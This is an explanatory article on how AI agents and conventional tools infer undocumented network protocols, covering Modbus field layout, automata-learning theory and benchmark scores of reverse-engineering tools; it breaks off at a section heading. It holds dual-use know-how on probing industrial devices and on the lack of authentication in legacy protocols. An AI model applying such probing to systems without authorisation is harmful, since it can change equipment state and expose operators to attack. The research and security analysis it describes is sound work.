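# AI agents as protocol reverse engineers: how far they can infer undocumented interfaces, and the security risks

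## What it means to infer an undocumented interface

A protocol is the set of rules by which two programs or devices exchange messages. Some protocols are public standards, so anyone can read the document and write software that follows it. Many others have no such document, or the manufacturer keeps it private, so anyone else who wants to use the device or service faces an undocumented interface. Protocol reverse engineering means recovering the rules from the protocol's traffic, its behaviour or a program that implements it. *Specification-based Protocol Obfuscation* (Duchêne, Alata and colleagues, 2018) dates the first automated tools to 2004. Before that, people did the work mostly by hand, slowly and with many mistakes.

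An AI agent, meaning a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task, can now take on parts of this work. How much an agent can work out about an undocumented interface, and from what evidence, matters in practice because a great deal of old equipment has no usable documentation. It also matters for security, since some systems have stayed safe partly because few people made the effort to learn how they communicate. Developers who test an agent inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine what the agent can reach, also need to know whether an unfamiliar service at the sandbox's boundary will impede the agent.

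### What there is to recover

A message arrives as an unbroken sequence of bytes, and its format is the way those bytes divide into fields. *SEMPRE* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a format as an ordered list of byte ranges that cover the whole message without overlapping. A message of *n* bytes has *n* − 1 places where a boundary could fall, so there are 2^(*n* − 1) ways to divide it, or 2,048 for a twelve-byte message.

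Once a message has been correctly split into fields, the next problem is to infer what each field is for, known as its field semantics. One field may hold the length of what follows, another a command, and another a checksum that lets the receiver detect damage. The two problems depend on each other, because identifying a length field shows where a later field ends, but the length is hard to spot if the boundaries are wrong.

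Inferring an interface also means working out the order of its messages. A state machine is a model of which messages the other side accepts at each stage and what each one changes. *DYNPRE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from SMB2, Microsoft's file-sharing protocol. The client and server first negotiate, then set up a session, during which the server picks a random session number that every later request must carry. When the client opens a shared folder, the server issues another number, valid only for that folder and only until the client disconnects from it. Someone who knew every field of every SMB2 message but didn't know these rules would send well-formed requests that the server would refuse. Luo and colleagues examined 50 protocols, 30 public and 20 proprietary, and found such session-bound values in 16.

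### Where the evidence comes from

The easiest evidence to collect is a trace, a recording of messages that passed over a network. Learning from traces without sending anything is passive observation. Probing means sending chosen messages and learning from the replies. *How Samba was written* (Tridgell, 2003) explains the difference by comparing it to learning French in a café. Samba is free software that lets other systems share files with Microsoft's. Its developers had only incomplete and partly inaccurate documents to go on, and the work took twelve years. They observed network traffic, much as a café visitor learns the word for bread by noting what customers ask for and what the waiter brings. But this method teaches only the words that customers use. To learn the swear words, the visitor has to step on the waiter's foot. The developers did the equivalent by requesting files that did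 not exist and recording the error that came back.

The remaining evidence is the binary, the compiled program without its source code. An analyst can read it, or run it on a message and track which instructions use which bytes, which is called taint analysis. If the program always loads two neighbouring bytes together, combines them into one number and uses that number to decide how much more to read, those bytes are almost certainly a two-byte length field. The binary provides much richer evidence than a trace, but it can also mislead. *BINPRE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks the first two bytes of a message one at a time, which led older tools to report two fields where there is one. Padding that the program rarely reads leaves almost no evidence, and the paper's own tool identified none of it.

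What a study's result means depends on which source it used. A binary already contains the protocol's rules in executable form, so a tool that recovers the protocol from one does not show that anyone could do the same from outside. Many people can only work from outside. Luo and colleagues point to embedded devices, whose internal software is often hard to extract and hard to run elsewhere. Malware analysts, by contrast, tend to have the binary but no traffic, because the server it reported to is gone and nobody recorded the messages. Encryption makes recorded traffic close to useless, but, as Duchêne and colleagues note, someone who has the program can get at messages before it encrypts them.

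Work with language models covers both cases, often under the same name. The survey *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists one project that analyzed proprietary industrial protocols from raw protocol data, supplemented with existing protocol knowledge, and another that analyzed malware protocols from decompiled code, which is a binary translated back into something like source code. A success rate from one of these projects is weak evidence of how well the other approach works.

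### Twelve bytes of Modbus

Modbus, which has connected industrial controllers, sensors and drives since 1979, is a good illustration because its documentation gives the right answer. The table below breaks down two 12-byte requests, with each byte written as two hexadecimal digits. The first, from Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006), is for the contents of a device's register 5, a 16-bit storage slot. The second, from uModbus' *Decompose requests*, is for the state of three on/off outputs.

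| Field | Size in bytes | First request | Second request | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | 2 | 15 01 | 00 08 | Matches a reply to its request |
| Protocol identifier | 2 | 00 00 | 00 00 | Marks the message as Modbus |
| Length | 2 | 00 06 | 00 06 | Number of bytes still to come |
| Unit identifier | 1 | FF | 01 | Picks out a device behind a gateway |
| Function code | 1 | 03 | 01 | The kind of action wanted |
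| Starting address | 2 | 00 04 | 00 64 | Where to begin reading |
| Quantity | 2 | 00 01 | 00 03 | How many items to read |

An observer who has the bytes but not the field names can still infer a fair amount quickly. In both messages the sixth byte is 06 and exactly six bytes follow it, which suggests a length, and a few longer messages would confirm the guess. If the trace includes replies, the first two bytes of each request reappear at the start of its reply, so they probably match replies to requests. The replies also show that the last field is a count, since a request for one register returns two bytes of data and a request for ten returns twenty.

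Other questions remain open however long the observer watches. The length field is two bytes wide, but Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) caps a complete message over TCP at 260 bytes, and the field doesn't count the first six. Its value therefore never exceeds 254, and its first byte is zero in every legitimate message. The traffic fits three constant zeros followed by a one-byte length just as well as it fits the true layout. An observer who chooses the correct layout is relying, with good reason, on a general sense of how engineers lay out messages rather than on evidence from the trace. Luo and colleagues describe a real error of this kind, in which the trace-based tool Netzob put the top byte of an SMB2 length field into the preceding field because that byte was always zero.

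Statistical comparison can also produce false matches. In the slides for their talk, Luo and colleagues line up two Modbus-style messages by matching equal bytes, as an alignment program would. This pairs the function code of one message with half of an address in the other because both are 01.

A trace also contains only what the clients did. If the only client is a monitoring screen that reads values, the trace contains no writes. The bytes also don't show whether register 5 holds, for example, a temperature or a pump's speed, because Modbus-IDA leaves that mapping entirely to the manufacturer. Register 5 even appears in the message as 4, because Modbus counts addresses from zero.

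Probing would settle some of this. A Modbus server returns different error codes for an unknown function, an invalid address and an invalid value, so even a rejected request reveals something about the interface. But on a protocol with write commands, a badly chosen probe can change the state of the machine at the other end. The server's binary would show the width of the length field, and if it came from the device in question, it might also show what register 5 measures.

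Like many published tests, this example is flawed as a test of language models. Modbus manuals are all over the web, so a model that labels these twelve bytes correctly may be recognising them rather than inferring their meaning. Researchers call this problem contamination, which means that the target of the test was in the model's training data. A good score on Modbus is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would infer an unfamiliar protocol.

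### Scoring a guess

Seven fields have six internal boundaries between them. Suppose a tool proposes five boundaries for the Modbus request and four are right. Its precision, the share of its proposals that are correct, is 4/5, or 0.80. Its recall, the share of the true boundaries that it found, is 4/6, or 0.67. The F1 score combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

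Suppose the tool reads the protocol identifier and the length as a single four-byte number, splits the starting address in half, and joins the second half to the quantity. Four of the five boundaries it proposed are correct, as before. But if a field counts as correct only when both of its ends are right, the tool has found three fields: the transaction identifier, the unit identifier and the function code. It proposed six fields and there are seven, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.43, and F1 drops to 0.46, even though the guess is the same.

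Papers differ on which of these they report. Jiang and colleagues give F1 for boundaries and, separately, the share of true fields recovered with both ends correct, which they call perfection. The two scores can differ widely. On Modbus, one trace-based tool scored 0.79 for boundaries and 0.32 for perfection. Xu and colleagues criticize boundary scoring for reducing the penalty for wrong boundaries and say they score whole fields instead, though a paragraph earlier they define precision in terms of boundaries. An F1 of 0.8 in one paper and 0.4 in another may therefore describe tools of similar quality, and neither boundary nor whole-field scores cover the state machine.

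### Understanding, permission and flaws

Most people who do this work have ordinary reasons. Samba's developers wanted computers from different makers to share files. Malware analysts want to know what an infected machine sends to its controllers, and makers of intrusion detection systems need to recognise that traffic on a network. Security testers use a recovered format to build test messages that get past a program's first checks. Attackers want the same knowledge and use the same techniques to get it. Duchêne and colleagues mention theft of intellectual property and counterfeiting among their motives.

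Some legal distinctions depend partly on where the evidence comes from. Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it. Decompiling it without the owner's consent is lawful only where that is indispensable to make an independently created program work with it, and only for the parts needed for that purpose. Samba's developers kept to the more cautious approach of not taking Microsoft's code apart, according to Samba's own page about myths surrounding the project. The directive deals with copyright in programs, however, and does not give anyone permission to connect to someone else's machine.

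Understanding an interface is different from being authorised to use it, but not every interface enforces that difference. The Modbus specification is public, and the traditional protocol does not check who is sending. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counts this lack of authentication among the core weaknesses of older industrial protocols. According to a summary of the guidance in Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, an attacker who gets onto such a network can issue unauthorised commands. Knowledge of the protocol and a connection are enough, even without the owner's permission. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* also include Modbus Security, a newer variant in which client and server identify themselves with digital certificates. A server that enforces this should refuse a client without a valid certificate, however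 well the client knows the format.

Bellovin and Bush, arguing for open discussion of security weaknesses, quote Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should remain secure if it falls into enemy hands. Interfaces that are safe only while nobody knows how to address them break this rule, and they are most at risk if agents make protocol reverse engineering easy.

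Finding a flaw takes a further step beyond inferring the interface. Jiang and colleagues passed the fields their tool had inferred to a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of malformed messages to see what breaks. The fuzzer found a previously unknown memory error that can crash FreeMODBUS, an implementation of the Modbus protocol. The inferred fields helped, since the fuzzer did not find the error when it used the output of competing tools. But the error was in that one program rather than in the publicly documented rules of Modbus, and finding it took a separate search.

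## What theory says about learning from observation and from probing

In the Modbus example, some questions could not be answered by observation, however long it continued. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have worked out when such questions can be answered and how much work that takes. Their results hold for any learner, whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent.

Most of the results concern the state machine rather than the message format. In these results, each kind of message is a letter, a conversation is a string of letters, and the interface is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that can change state as each letter arrives. An automaton's language is the set of strings it accepts, and a language is regular if some finite automaton can recognise it.

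A simple example is an invented server with two possible messages, N (a valid user name) and P (the matching password). N always puts the server in a state where it waits for a password. P opens the session from that state, but has no effect at the start or when the session is already open. After each message, the learner can see only whether the session is open. The language of this three-state machine is the set of message strings that leave the session open, such as NP or NNP.

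### What watching leaves undecided

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no single learner can identify every regular language from valid examples alone. Gold's learner receives an endless sequence of valid strings that includes every valid string, and it guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if at some point its guess is right and never changes again.

A limit on file reads shows why. Suppose a server may or may not have a maximum number of reads per session, and the observer sees only sessions the server allowed. Suppose also that a learner always finds the maximum when there is one. If it sees only sessions with at most one read, it must eventually settle on a maximum of one. If it then starts seeing sessions with two reads as well, it must eventually settle on two, and so on for every larger number. Over the whole sequence, the learner sees sessions with every number of reads,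 so the right answer is that there is no maximum, but the learner never stops changing its answer. Any learner that always finds the maximum when there is one therefore fails when there is none.

The theorem applies when the learner must identify the language exactly, must handle every regular language, and never sees a string marked as invalid. Gold also proved that a learner who sees both valid and invalid strings, correctly labelled, can identify every regular language and many more complicated ones, although it may never know that it has done so. Real traces fall between these two cases because they contain error replies, but only to the mistakes that clients happened to make. Prior knowledge can also remove the problem. If the observer knows that the maximum is 5, 10, 20 or unlimited, guessing the lowest limit that fits the sessions so far will eventually give the right answer.

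Labelled examples help only if they are the right ones. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) defines a characteristic sample, roughly a set of accepted and rejected strings that is enough for a given algorithm to identify a given language. Ordinary traffic may not contain such a set. If every client of the login server sends N and then P, the trace shows the session closed at the start, closed after N, and open after NP. The smallest automaton that fits this trace has two states, and in it P alone opens the session, so an observer who preferred the simplest explanation would conclude that the server needs no user name. Seeing P sent first with no effect would rule that out, but a well-behaved client never sends P first.

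### The cost of the simplest fit

Preferring the smallest machine is still a reasonable rule, but identifying it exactly can take a very large amount of computation. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a given set of labelled strings is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size). Accepting a machine close to the smallest doesn't make the problem easy in general either. Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine whose size stays within any fixed power of the smallest one's.

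The exact problem remains NP-complete when the learner has a recorded conversation instead of an arbitrary collection of strings, even though the recording shows the result after every message. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) proved this in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* for data from one continuous run with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. They give trace-based reverse engineering as an example, since the learner can't restart the system or explore it systematically. Whether an approximate answer from a single run is also hard to find remains open.

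The proof starts from graph colouring, an NP-complete problem in which neighbouring points must get different colours. It turns any colouring problem into a trace in which each point becomes a string. Strings for neighbouring points must lead to different states, because some continuation gets a yes after one and a no after the other. Finding the fewest states is therefore at least as hard as finding the fewest colours. This result concerns the worst traces, however. Dumitru and colleagues point out that polynomial-time algorithms exist for samples with the right contents, including characteristic samples and samples that label every string up to a sufficient length.

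A learner might also avoid the problem by predicting the server's replies without producing an automaton. A neural network that did this would be enough for many purposes, and Gold's 1978 result does not rule it out. Kearns and Valiant did rule it out, under certain assumptions, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). Their learner receives random labelled examples from an unknown but fixed distribution, may express its answer in any form that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, and only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. A polynomial-time method that achieved this for all finite automata and all distributions could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem and factor a class of large numbers that researchers believe to be hard to factor.

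Kearns and Valiant's argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key encryption anyone can encrypt a message, so the eavesdropper can produce any number of pairs of plain and encrypted text. If she could learn from these pairs how to decrypt, the cipher would be useless. Yet the decryption rule is small, and anyone who holds the private key can apply it easily. Kearns and Valiant simplified decryption until finite automata of moderate size could do it.

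The result assumes that these number problems are hard, which nobody has proved. The assumption is about how the work of solving them grows as keys get longer, so factoring one particular key would not refute it. The learner also cannot choose which examples it sees, and this matters a great deal.

### L* on the login machine

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, lets the learner choose its questions. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language. For the login server, this means starting a fresh session, sending the messages and checking whether the session is open. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess at the machine. An imagined teacher either confirms the guess or returns a counterexample, a string that the guess and the real machine classify differently.

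The learner records the answers in an observation table. Each row is a string it has sent, and each column is a continuation added to that string. Strings with identical rows count as the same state until a later answer distinguishes them. Before making a guess, the learner extends the table until it is closed and consistent. The table is closed if sending one more message from any known state always leads to a row that matches a known state. It is consistent if any two strings with identical rows still have identical rows after the same message is added to both.

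On the login machine, the learner first tries sending nothing, N alone, and P alone. The session stays closed each time, so the learner guesses a machine with one state, in which the session never opens. The teacher returns NP as a counterexample, and the learner adds N and NP to its rows. Sending nothing and sending N now look like the same state, since both leave the session closed, but a further P opens the session only after N. This makes the table inconsistent, so the learner adds P as a column.

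| String sent | Session open? | Open after a further P? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | no | no | Start |
| N | no | yes | Waiting for password |
| NP | yes | yes | Open |
| P | no | no | Start |
| NN | no | yes | Waiting for password |
| NPN | no | yes | Waiting for password |
| NPP | yes | yes | Open |

The top three rows all differ, so there are three states. The other four rows show where the remaining messages lead. For example, NPN has the same row as N, so a new user name in an open session takes the server back to waiting for a password. The teacher confirms this second guess. The run took two equivalence queries and eleven different membership queries, including P sent first, which never appeared in ordinary traffic.

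Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gives the general bound: L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. A set of Oxford lecture notes, *DFA learning*, has an explicit count for a version of the algorithm. With *m* states, *k* kinds of message and a longest counterexample of *n* messages, it needs at most

*m*²(1 + *k*) + *m* log *n*

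membership queries. That comes to 30 for the login machine. For a much larger machine with 100 states and 50 kinds of message it comes to a little over 510,000, or about an hour and a half at 100 queries a second.

Automata that are infeasible to learn from random examples, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, become fairly easy to learn once the learner can ask its own questions and a teacher corrects its guesses. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) implements L\* in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proves properties of the executable code itself. As long as the language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, the program stops, and its answer has no more states than the smallest correct machine. The answer is guaranteed to be correct only if the teacher also never confirms a wrong guess.

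### Testing in place of a teacher

A real server can more or less answer membership queries, but it can't confirm that a diagram of its behavior is correct. The usual substitute is to send many test sequences and compare each reply with what the guess predicts. Any mismatch is a counterexample. If there is none, the guess may be right, or the tests may have missed the difference. Mascherbauer and Aichernig include a teacher of this kind, which tries random strings. They prove that the program stops when it uses this teacher, but not that the result is correct.

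Angluin worked out how many random tests each of a learner's guesses must pass to give a chosen level of confidence in the final one. For 95% confidence that the final guess is wrong on less than 1% of strings, the first guess must pass only 369 tests, the second 439, and each later guess about 69 more than the one before. But the 1% refers to strings drawn in the same way as the tests, so a guess can pass them all and still have a fault that random strings almost never reach.

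A tester who wants certainty has to assume a limit on how many states the guess has missed, because the replies alone can't show when it is safe to stop. With *k* missed states, the real machine's replies may differ from the guess only after one particular sequence of *k* + 1 messages. If there are *b* kinds of message, there are *b*^(*k* + 1) sequences of that length, and the tester may have to try all of them from each known state. With 50 kinds of message, ruling out two missed states takes up to 125,000 sequences per known state, or 21 minutes at 100 sequences a second. Ruling out four takes up to 312.5 million sequences per known state, or 36 days.

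L* also needs a manageable list of messages, which a raw protocol does not supply, since even twelve bytes can take 2^96 values. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* (2022) notes that trying every possible input would make learning a communication protocol infeasible, so researchers group inputs into a few abstract kinds. A person usually designs these groups and must already understand much of the message format to do so. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) automates part of this step with an algorithm that finds a small set of representative inputs at which the machine's behaviour changes, then generalises from them to ranges of values.

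The algorithm also assumes that the learner can return the machine to its starting state before each query and that the same messages always get the same reply. Both conditions usually hold for a test server on a laptop, but neither may hold for a controller that is running a pump.

Choosing the queries seems to help even when testing is imperfect. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) compared three methods on machines from SYNTCOMP, a benchmark collection that includes many controllers for sharing a resource among several users. L*, with random walks in place of equivalence queries, produced a model that passed every check on 77.3% of the benchmarks. RPNI, a standard algorithm for passive observation, reached 56.0% with between 5,000 and 30,000 recorded traces per machine. State-space models, a type of neural network, reached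 33.3% and needed far more data. The comparison left out runs of L* that timed out, which may overstate its success rate. RPNI may also have had an advantage, because its traces came from random walks through the true machine, which probably cover more of its behaviour than ordinary client traffic would.

Work on real devices suggests the same. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* cites an earlier study by its authors in which passive learning from randomly generated inputs needed a significantly larger data set than active learning to cover the same behaviour.

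### The combination lock

Some behaviour is designed to be hard to discover by probing. Suppose a server has a function that works only after the client sends one particular *n*-bit value, and every wrong value gets the same refusal. Angluin shows that a learner may need 2^*n* − 1 queries to find that value. In the argument, an opponent has not yet fixed the secret and answers no to every guess while at least two values remain. Each no eliminates one candidate and is consistent with all earlier answers.

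This is consistent with the polynomial bound on L*, even though an automaton that accepts a single *n*-bit string needs only *n* + 2 states, because the bound assumes a teacher that supplies counterexamples. When the L* learner guesses that nothing ever opens the lock, the teacher has to return a counterexample, and the only one is the secret itself. A real server does not supply counterexamples, so the learner has to find the secret on its own, which is nearly all of the work in this case.

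A random 32-bit value has about 4.3 billion possibilities. Trying them all takes about 497 days at 100 probes a second, and on average the right one is found halfway through. If the server allows only one attempt a second, the full search takes 136 years. Searching for a 128-bit key is infeasible, since even at a billion guesses a second it would take around 10^22 years. A more capable agent has no advantage here, because random values have no pattern to find.

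A learner can also be right about almost every random string while naming the wrong combination for the lock. Angluin shows that the number of examples needed for this accuracy grows only in proportion to *n*. High accuracy on random messages is therefore poor evidence that a model includes the behavior a password protects.

Some random-looking values aren't locks, though. The session numbers in SMB2 look arbitrary, but the server sends them to the client, so a prober that completes the login can read them. A checksum blocks anyone who doesn't know the formula, but it isn't a secret, and trying all 65,536 values of a 16-bit checksum takes only 11 minutes at 100 a second. The lower bound also assumes that a refusal reveals only that the guess was wrong. If the server indicated the first wrong byte of a four-byte value, about a thousand guesses would be enough.

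### What encryption hides and from whom

Encryption hides the content of every message from an observer. If the cipher is sound, predicting that content from the encrypted bytes even slightly better than chance would mean breaking the cipher, so a longer trace or a larger model doesn't help. The observer can usually still see each message's approximate length, timing and direction. If a client sends two short messages, waits for a short reply to each, and then receives a very long one, that could well be a login followed by a download. Such patterns give a rough outline of the state machine but almost nothing about the fields. A designer can obscure even the outline by padding messages to a standard length or sending dummy traffic.

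None of this applies to someone at either end of the connection, because a client program has to hold the keys for its own session. A prober doesn't need access to that program if the server accepts encrypted connections from anyone, because the prober can agree its own keys with the server. Encryption then stops passive observation but leaves probing about as easy as before. To keep out a prober, the server also has to check who is connecting, as Modbus Security does with certificates.

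Analyzing an endpoint has limits too. An analyst who takes apart a client can't recover the server's private key or another user's password, because the client doesn't contain them.

### Real protocols and worst cases

Theorems about the worst case may be a poor guide to protocols that engineers designed to be understood, since a real login procedure does not encode a graph-colouring problem. There is good evidence for this. In *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026) study how to learn the smallest machine that agrees with all the definite answers when some queries return "don't care". Deciding whether a machine of a given size exists is NP-hard, yet their program solved almost all of a standard set of benchmarks within 200 seconds each, while an earlier program solved only about half. Irie and colleagues likewise found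 that their algorithm needed far fewer queries in practice than its upper bound, because one counterexample often reveals a new state and a new kind of input together. Researchers have also used learned state machines to find security flaws in real implementations of TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites.

The objection is much weaker against the combination lock, because passwords and keys are deliberate worst cases and are common in real protocols. Gold's 1967 argument also still holds in part, since usage limits and rarely used functions are ordinary features that may never appear in a trace of normal traffic.

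Conventions help because they reduce the number of candidates. Angluin describes an idealised strategy in which the learner always proposes whatever most of the remaining candidates predict, so each counterexample eliminates at least half of them. The learner would then need at most 11 counterexamples to find the right one of the 2,048 ways to divide a twelve-byte message into fields. An engineer who knows that lengths usually come before the data they measure, and that fields are usually one, two or four bytes long, starts with far fewer candidates.

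A similar point comes up in debates about how children learn grammar, where many cognitive scientists invoke Gold's theorem. Johnson (2004) sets out the reasoning: if children never learn which sentences are wrong, something else must stop them from settling on a language that is too permissive. Researchers disagree about whether that something is innate. For protocols, its source is clearer. Analysts have expectations from the many other protocols they know, and language models have similar expectations from their training data, whether they observe or probe.

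These expectations can be wrong, and more data of the same kind may not correct them. In Modbus, convention rightly assigns the always-zero byte to the length field. Suppose another manufacturer copied the layout but used that byte to switch on a maintenance mode that ordinary clients never enter. The traffic would look the same and suggest the same interpretation, so an observer could watch for years without finding the mistake. A prober would find it only by doubting the convention enough to test it.

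## Tests of purpose-built inference tools

Researchers have been building conventions about message formats into software since 2004, before language models could apply them. Some of these tools use only a network trace, some also send requests to a server, and some monitor a binary as it reads each message. Much of the variation in their scores comes from these differences in evidence. The tools published before 2025 contain no language model, and developers of newer systems use the older tools' scores as the baseline.

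### Comparing recorded messages

The Protocol Informatics project of 2004 borrowed sequence alignment from biology, where researchers use it to compare DNA by inserting gaps until as many letters as possible match. Applied to messages of the same type, it lines up their bytes in columns. Columns that are identical in every message probably belong to constant fields, and the rest to variable ones.

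Alignment works only on messages of the same type, so a tool has to sort messages by type before it knows their format. Duchêne and colleagues call sorting a key step, because messages of one type can look different and messages of different types can look alike. The alignment tools differ mainly in how they sort. Discoverer (2007) labels the parts of each message as text or binary, using patterns the analyst supplies, and groups messages by those labels. Netzob (2014) groups messages that resemble each other overall. NetPlier looks for a keyword, a field whose value gives the message's type, and groups messages by its value.

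NEMESYS (2018) handles one message at a time, so it doesn't need messages to be sorted. It compares the bits of each byte with those of the next and places field boundaries based on changes in their similarity. FieldHunter (2015) and BinaryInferno (2023) look for particular kinds of field. For example, FieldHunter can mark a value as a length if it rises and falls with the size of the message. BinaryInferno combines several detectors and searches for common arrangements, such as a length followed by that many bytes of data.

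Luo and colleagues tested all of these except Discoverer on 12 public protocols, including Modbus and other industrial protocols, as well as protocols for file sharing, web traffic and clock synchronisation. NEMESYS did best, with an average perfection score (the share of true fields with both ends correct) of 0.31. The other four scored 0.15 or 0.16.

More traffic of the same kind hardly improved the tools' scores. Luo and colleagues repeated the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 messages per protocol. From the smallest sample to the largest, Netzob's score stayed at 0.15, BinaryInferno's fell from 0.15 to 0.14, NEMESYS's rose from 0.29 to 0.32, and NetPlier's rose the most, from 0.14 to 0.21. As the Modbus example showed, some questions remain unanswered however long the trace is.

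### Learning from a server's replies

Luo and colleagues built DynPRE to query the server and so make up for poor traces. It replays the client's side of a recorded conversation, updating session-bound values as it goes. It then changes one byte of a request at a time and compares the replies. If changing neighbouring bytes has a similar effect, DynPRE joins them into one field.

SMB2 shows why this can work. The reserved, command and credit request fields sit next to each other in a request. Changing the reserved field doesn't affect the reply, because the server ignores it. Changing the command changes the type of reply. Changing the number of credits requested (credits limit how many requests a client may have open) changes the number the server grants. A trace in which all three fields rarely vary gives almost no sign of where one ends and the next begins.

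On the same 12 protocols, DynPRE reached a perfection score of 0.50 and a boundary F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for NEMESYS, the best trace-only tool. DynPRE also grouped messages by type more accurately than the three other tools that attempt this. It scored 0.94, on a scale where 1 means the groups match the true types exactly, and the others scored 0.72 to 0.83.

DynPRE's results varied widely with how much the server replied. On MQTT, a messaging protocol common in small devices, it recovered about 90% of fields when the client used the most reliable delivery mode, which involves more confirmation messages, and slightly over 80% in a less reliable mode. It did worse on AMQP, another messaging protocol, because the server sends nothing back once the connection is open, so DynPRE could observe little more than whether the server closed the connection. On NTP, which synchronises clocks,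 it recovered only about 20% of fields. NEMESYS did better than DynPRE on DNS, the protocol that looks up internet addresses, where the mix of text and numbers makes many field boundaries easy to spot.

DynPRE's advantage seems to come from knowing which change produced which reply, and not just from the extra messages it gained by probing. The theory of queries also supports this explanation. Luo and colleagues tested the effect of the extra messages by giving the other tools the server replies that DynPRE had collected. Netzob improved from 0.15 to 0.23 and NetPlier from 0.21 to 0.25, but BinaryInferno stayed at 0.14 and FieldHunter fell from 0.13 to 0.09. All of them remained far below DynPRE's 0.51 on that data set.

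Luo and colleagues had no documentation for five consumer devices with proprietary protocols, so they tested whether messages built from the inferred formats worked on the devices. They recorded the messages for seven actions, such as switching on a light, and had DynPRE infer their formats. They then generated new messages by varying or deleting fields. These triggered fifteen different actions, including switching the light off and dimming it, which they had not recorded.

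This is some of the best evidence in the older literature that a tool can learn an unfamiliar interface well enough to do something new with it. But the formats only had to be accurate enough for random variation to produce a neighbouring command, which requires much less than a complete description. Some of the devices also encrypted their traffic, and the researchers decrypted it with the devices' private keys, which an outsider would not normally have.

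DynPRE also sends a lot of traffic. Starting from 1,000 recorded messages, it took an average of 259 minutes per protocol, made 50,344 connection attempts and exchanged almost four million messages. That is fine on a laboratory server, but any competent monitoring on someone else's server would probably flag it. DynPRE opens a new session for every probe so that earlier probes don't interfere with later ones, but a new session doesn't reset state that belongs to the whole device. For example, if one probe switches off a lamp, the lamp is still off when the next probe arrives.

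### Watching a program read its input

Polyglot (2007) was the first tool to find message formats with taint analysis, which tracks how a program handles each byte. Polyglot and two later tools, AutoFormat and Tupni, treat consecutive bytes read by the same instruction as a field. Each adds further rules. Polyglot uses length fields to locate variable-size data, and Tupni looks for loops, because a program often processes a list of similar items by repeating the same instructions. According to Duchêne and colleagues, Dispatcher (2009), a tool for infiltrating botnets, can also find the point in a program where messages are still unencrypted.

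These rules depend on how the programmer wrote the code. Jiang and colleagues give an example from DNP3, a protocol for power and water systems. One implementation calculates a checksum over an eleven-byte block by reading one byte at a time, so the basic rule splits the block into eleven fields. Polyglot merges the block with the checksum that follows it. The same routine also runs over the first eight bytes of the message, which contain five fields. Tupni merges these into one field because a single loop handles all eight bytes in much the same way.

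BinPRE, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, lists the operations that involve each byte over the program's whole run, such as loading, comparing or shifting, and joins neighbouring bytes whose lists are similar. According to Xu and colleagues, it compares the lists with a sequence-alignment algorithm, a method previously used to compare messages. BinPRE then labels the fields using a set of detectors and corrects the labels by comparing messages with similar formats. On the five protocols where Jiang and colleagues could test this correction for command fields, it raised the F1 score from 0.35 to 0.80.

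Jiang and colleagues compared BinPRE with five other tools, three that use a binary and two that don't, on 50 messages from each of eight protocols. Four were industrial protocols (Modbus, S7comm, EtherNet/IP and DNP3) and four were general networking protocols (DNS, FTP, TFTP and HTTP). BinPRE had a perfection score of 0.73 and a boundary F1 of 0.86. For field semantics, its F1 was 0.74 for data type and 0.81 for function. It scored only 0.15 on text strings. On S7comm, the seventeen-year-old Polyglot method recovered 87% of the fields, while BinPRE recovered 60%.

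The table gives each tool's average perfection score in the two sets of tests. A dash means the researchers did not include the tool in that set.

| Tool | Evidence it uses | DynPRE's evaluation, 12 protocols | BinPRE's evaluation, 8 protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netzob | Trace | 0.15 | – |
| FieldHunter | Trace | 0.15 | – |
| NetPlier | Trace | 0.16 | – |
| BinaryInferno | Trace | 0.15 | 0.13 |
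| NEMESYS | Trace | 0.31 | – |
| DynPRE | Trace and server replies | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Tupni | Binary | – | 0.49 |
| AutoFormat | Binary | – | 0.59 |
| Polyglot | Binary | – | 0.60 |
| BinPRE | Binary | – | 0.73 |

Even the older binary tools did at least about twice as well as DynPRE in the same tests, which fits the earlier point that a binary already contains the rules. It is less clear how much a better format helps in practice. Jiang and colleagues gave each tool's output to a fuzzer and measured how many branches of the target program the fuzzer reached. They report 5% to 29% more branches with BinPRE than with the best older tool that uses a binary. But that figure pools the branches from three versions of BinPRE and compares them with a single version of each competitor. On its own, the full version of BinPRE reached more branches than Polyglot on Modbus and EtherNet/IP and slightly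 fewer on HTTP and FTP.

### Why one tool has several scores

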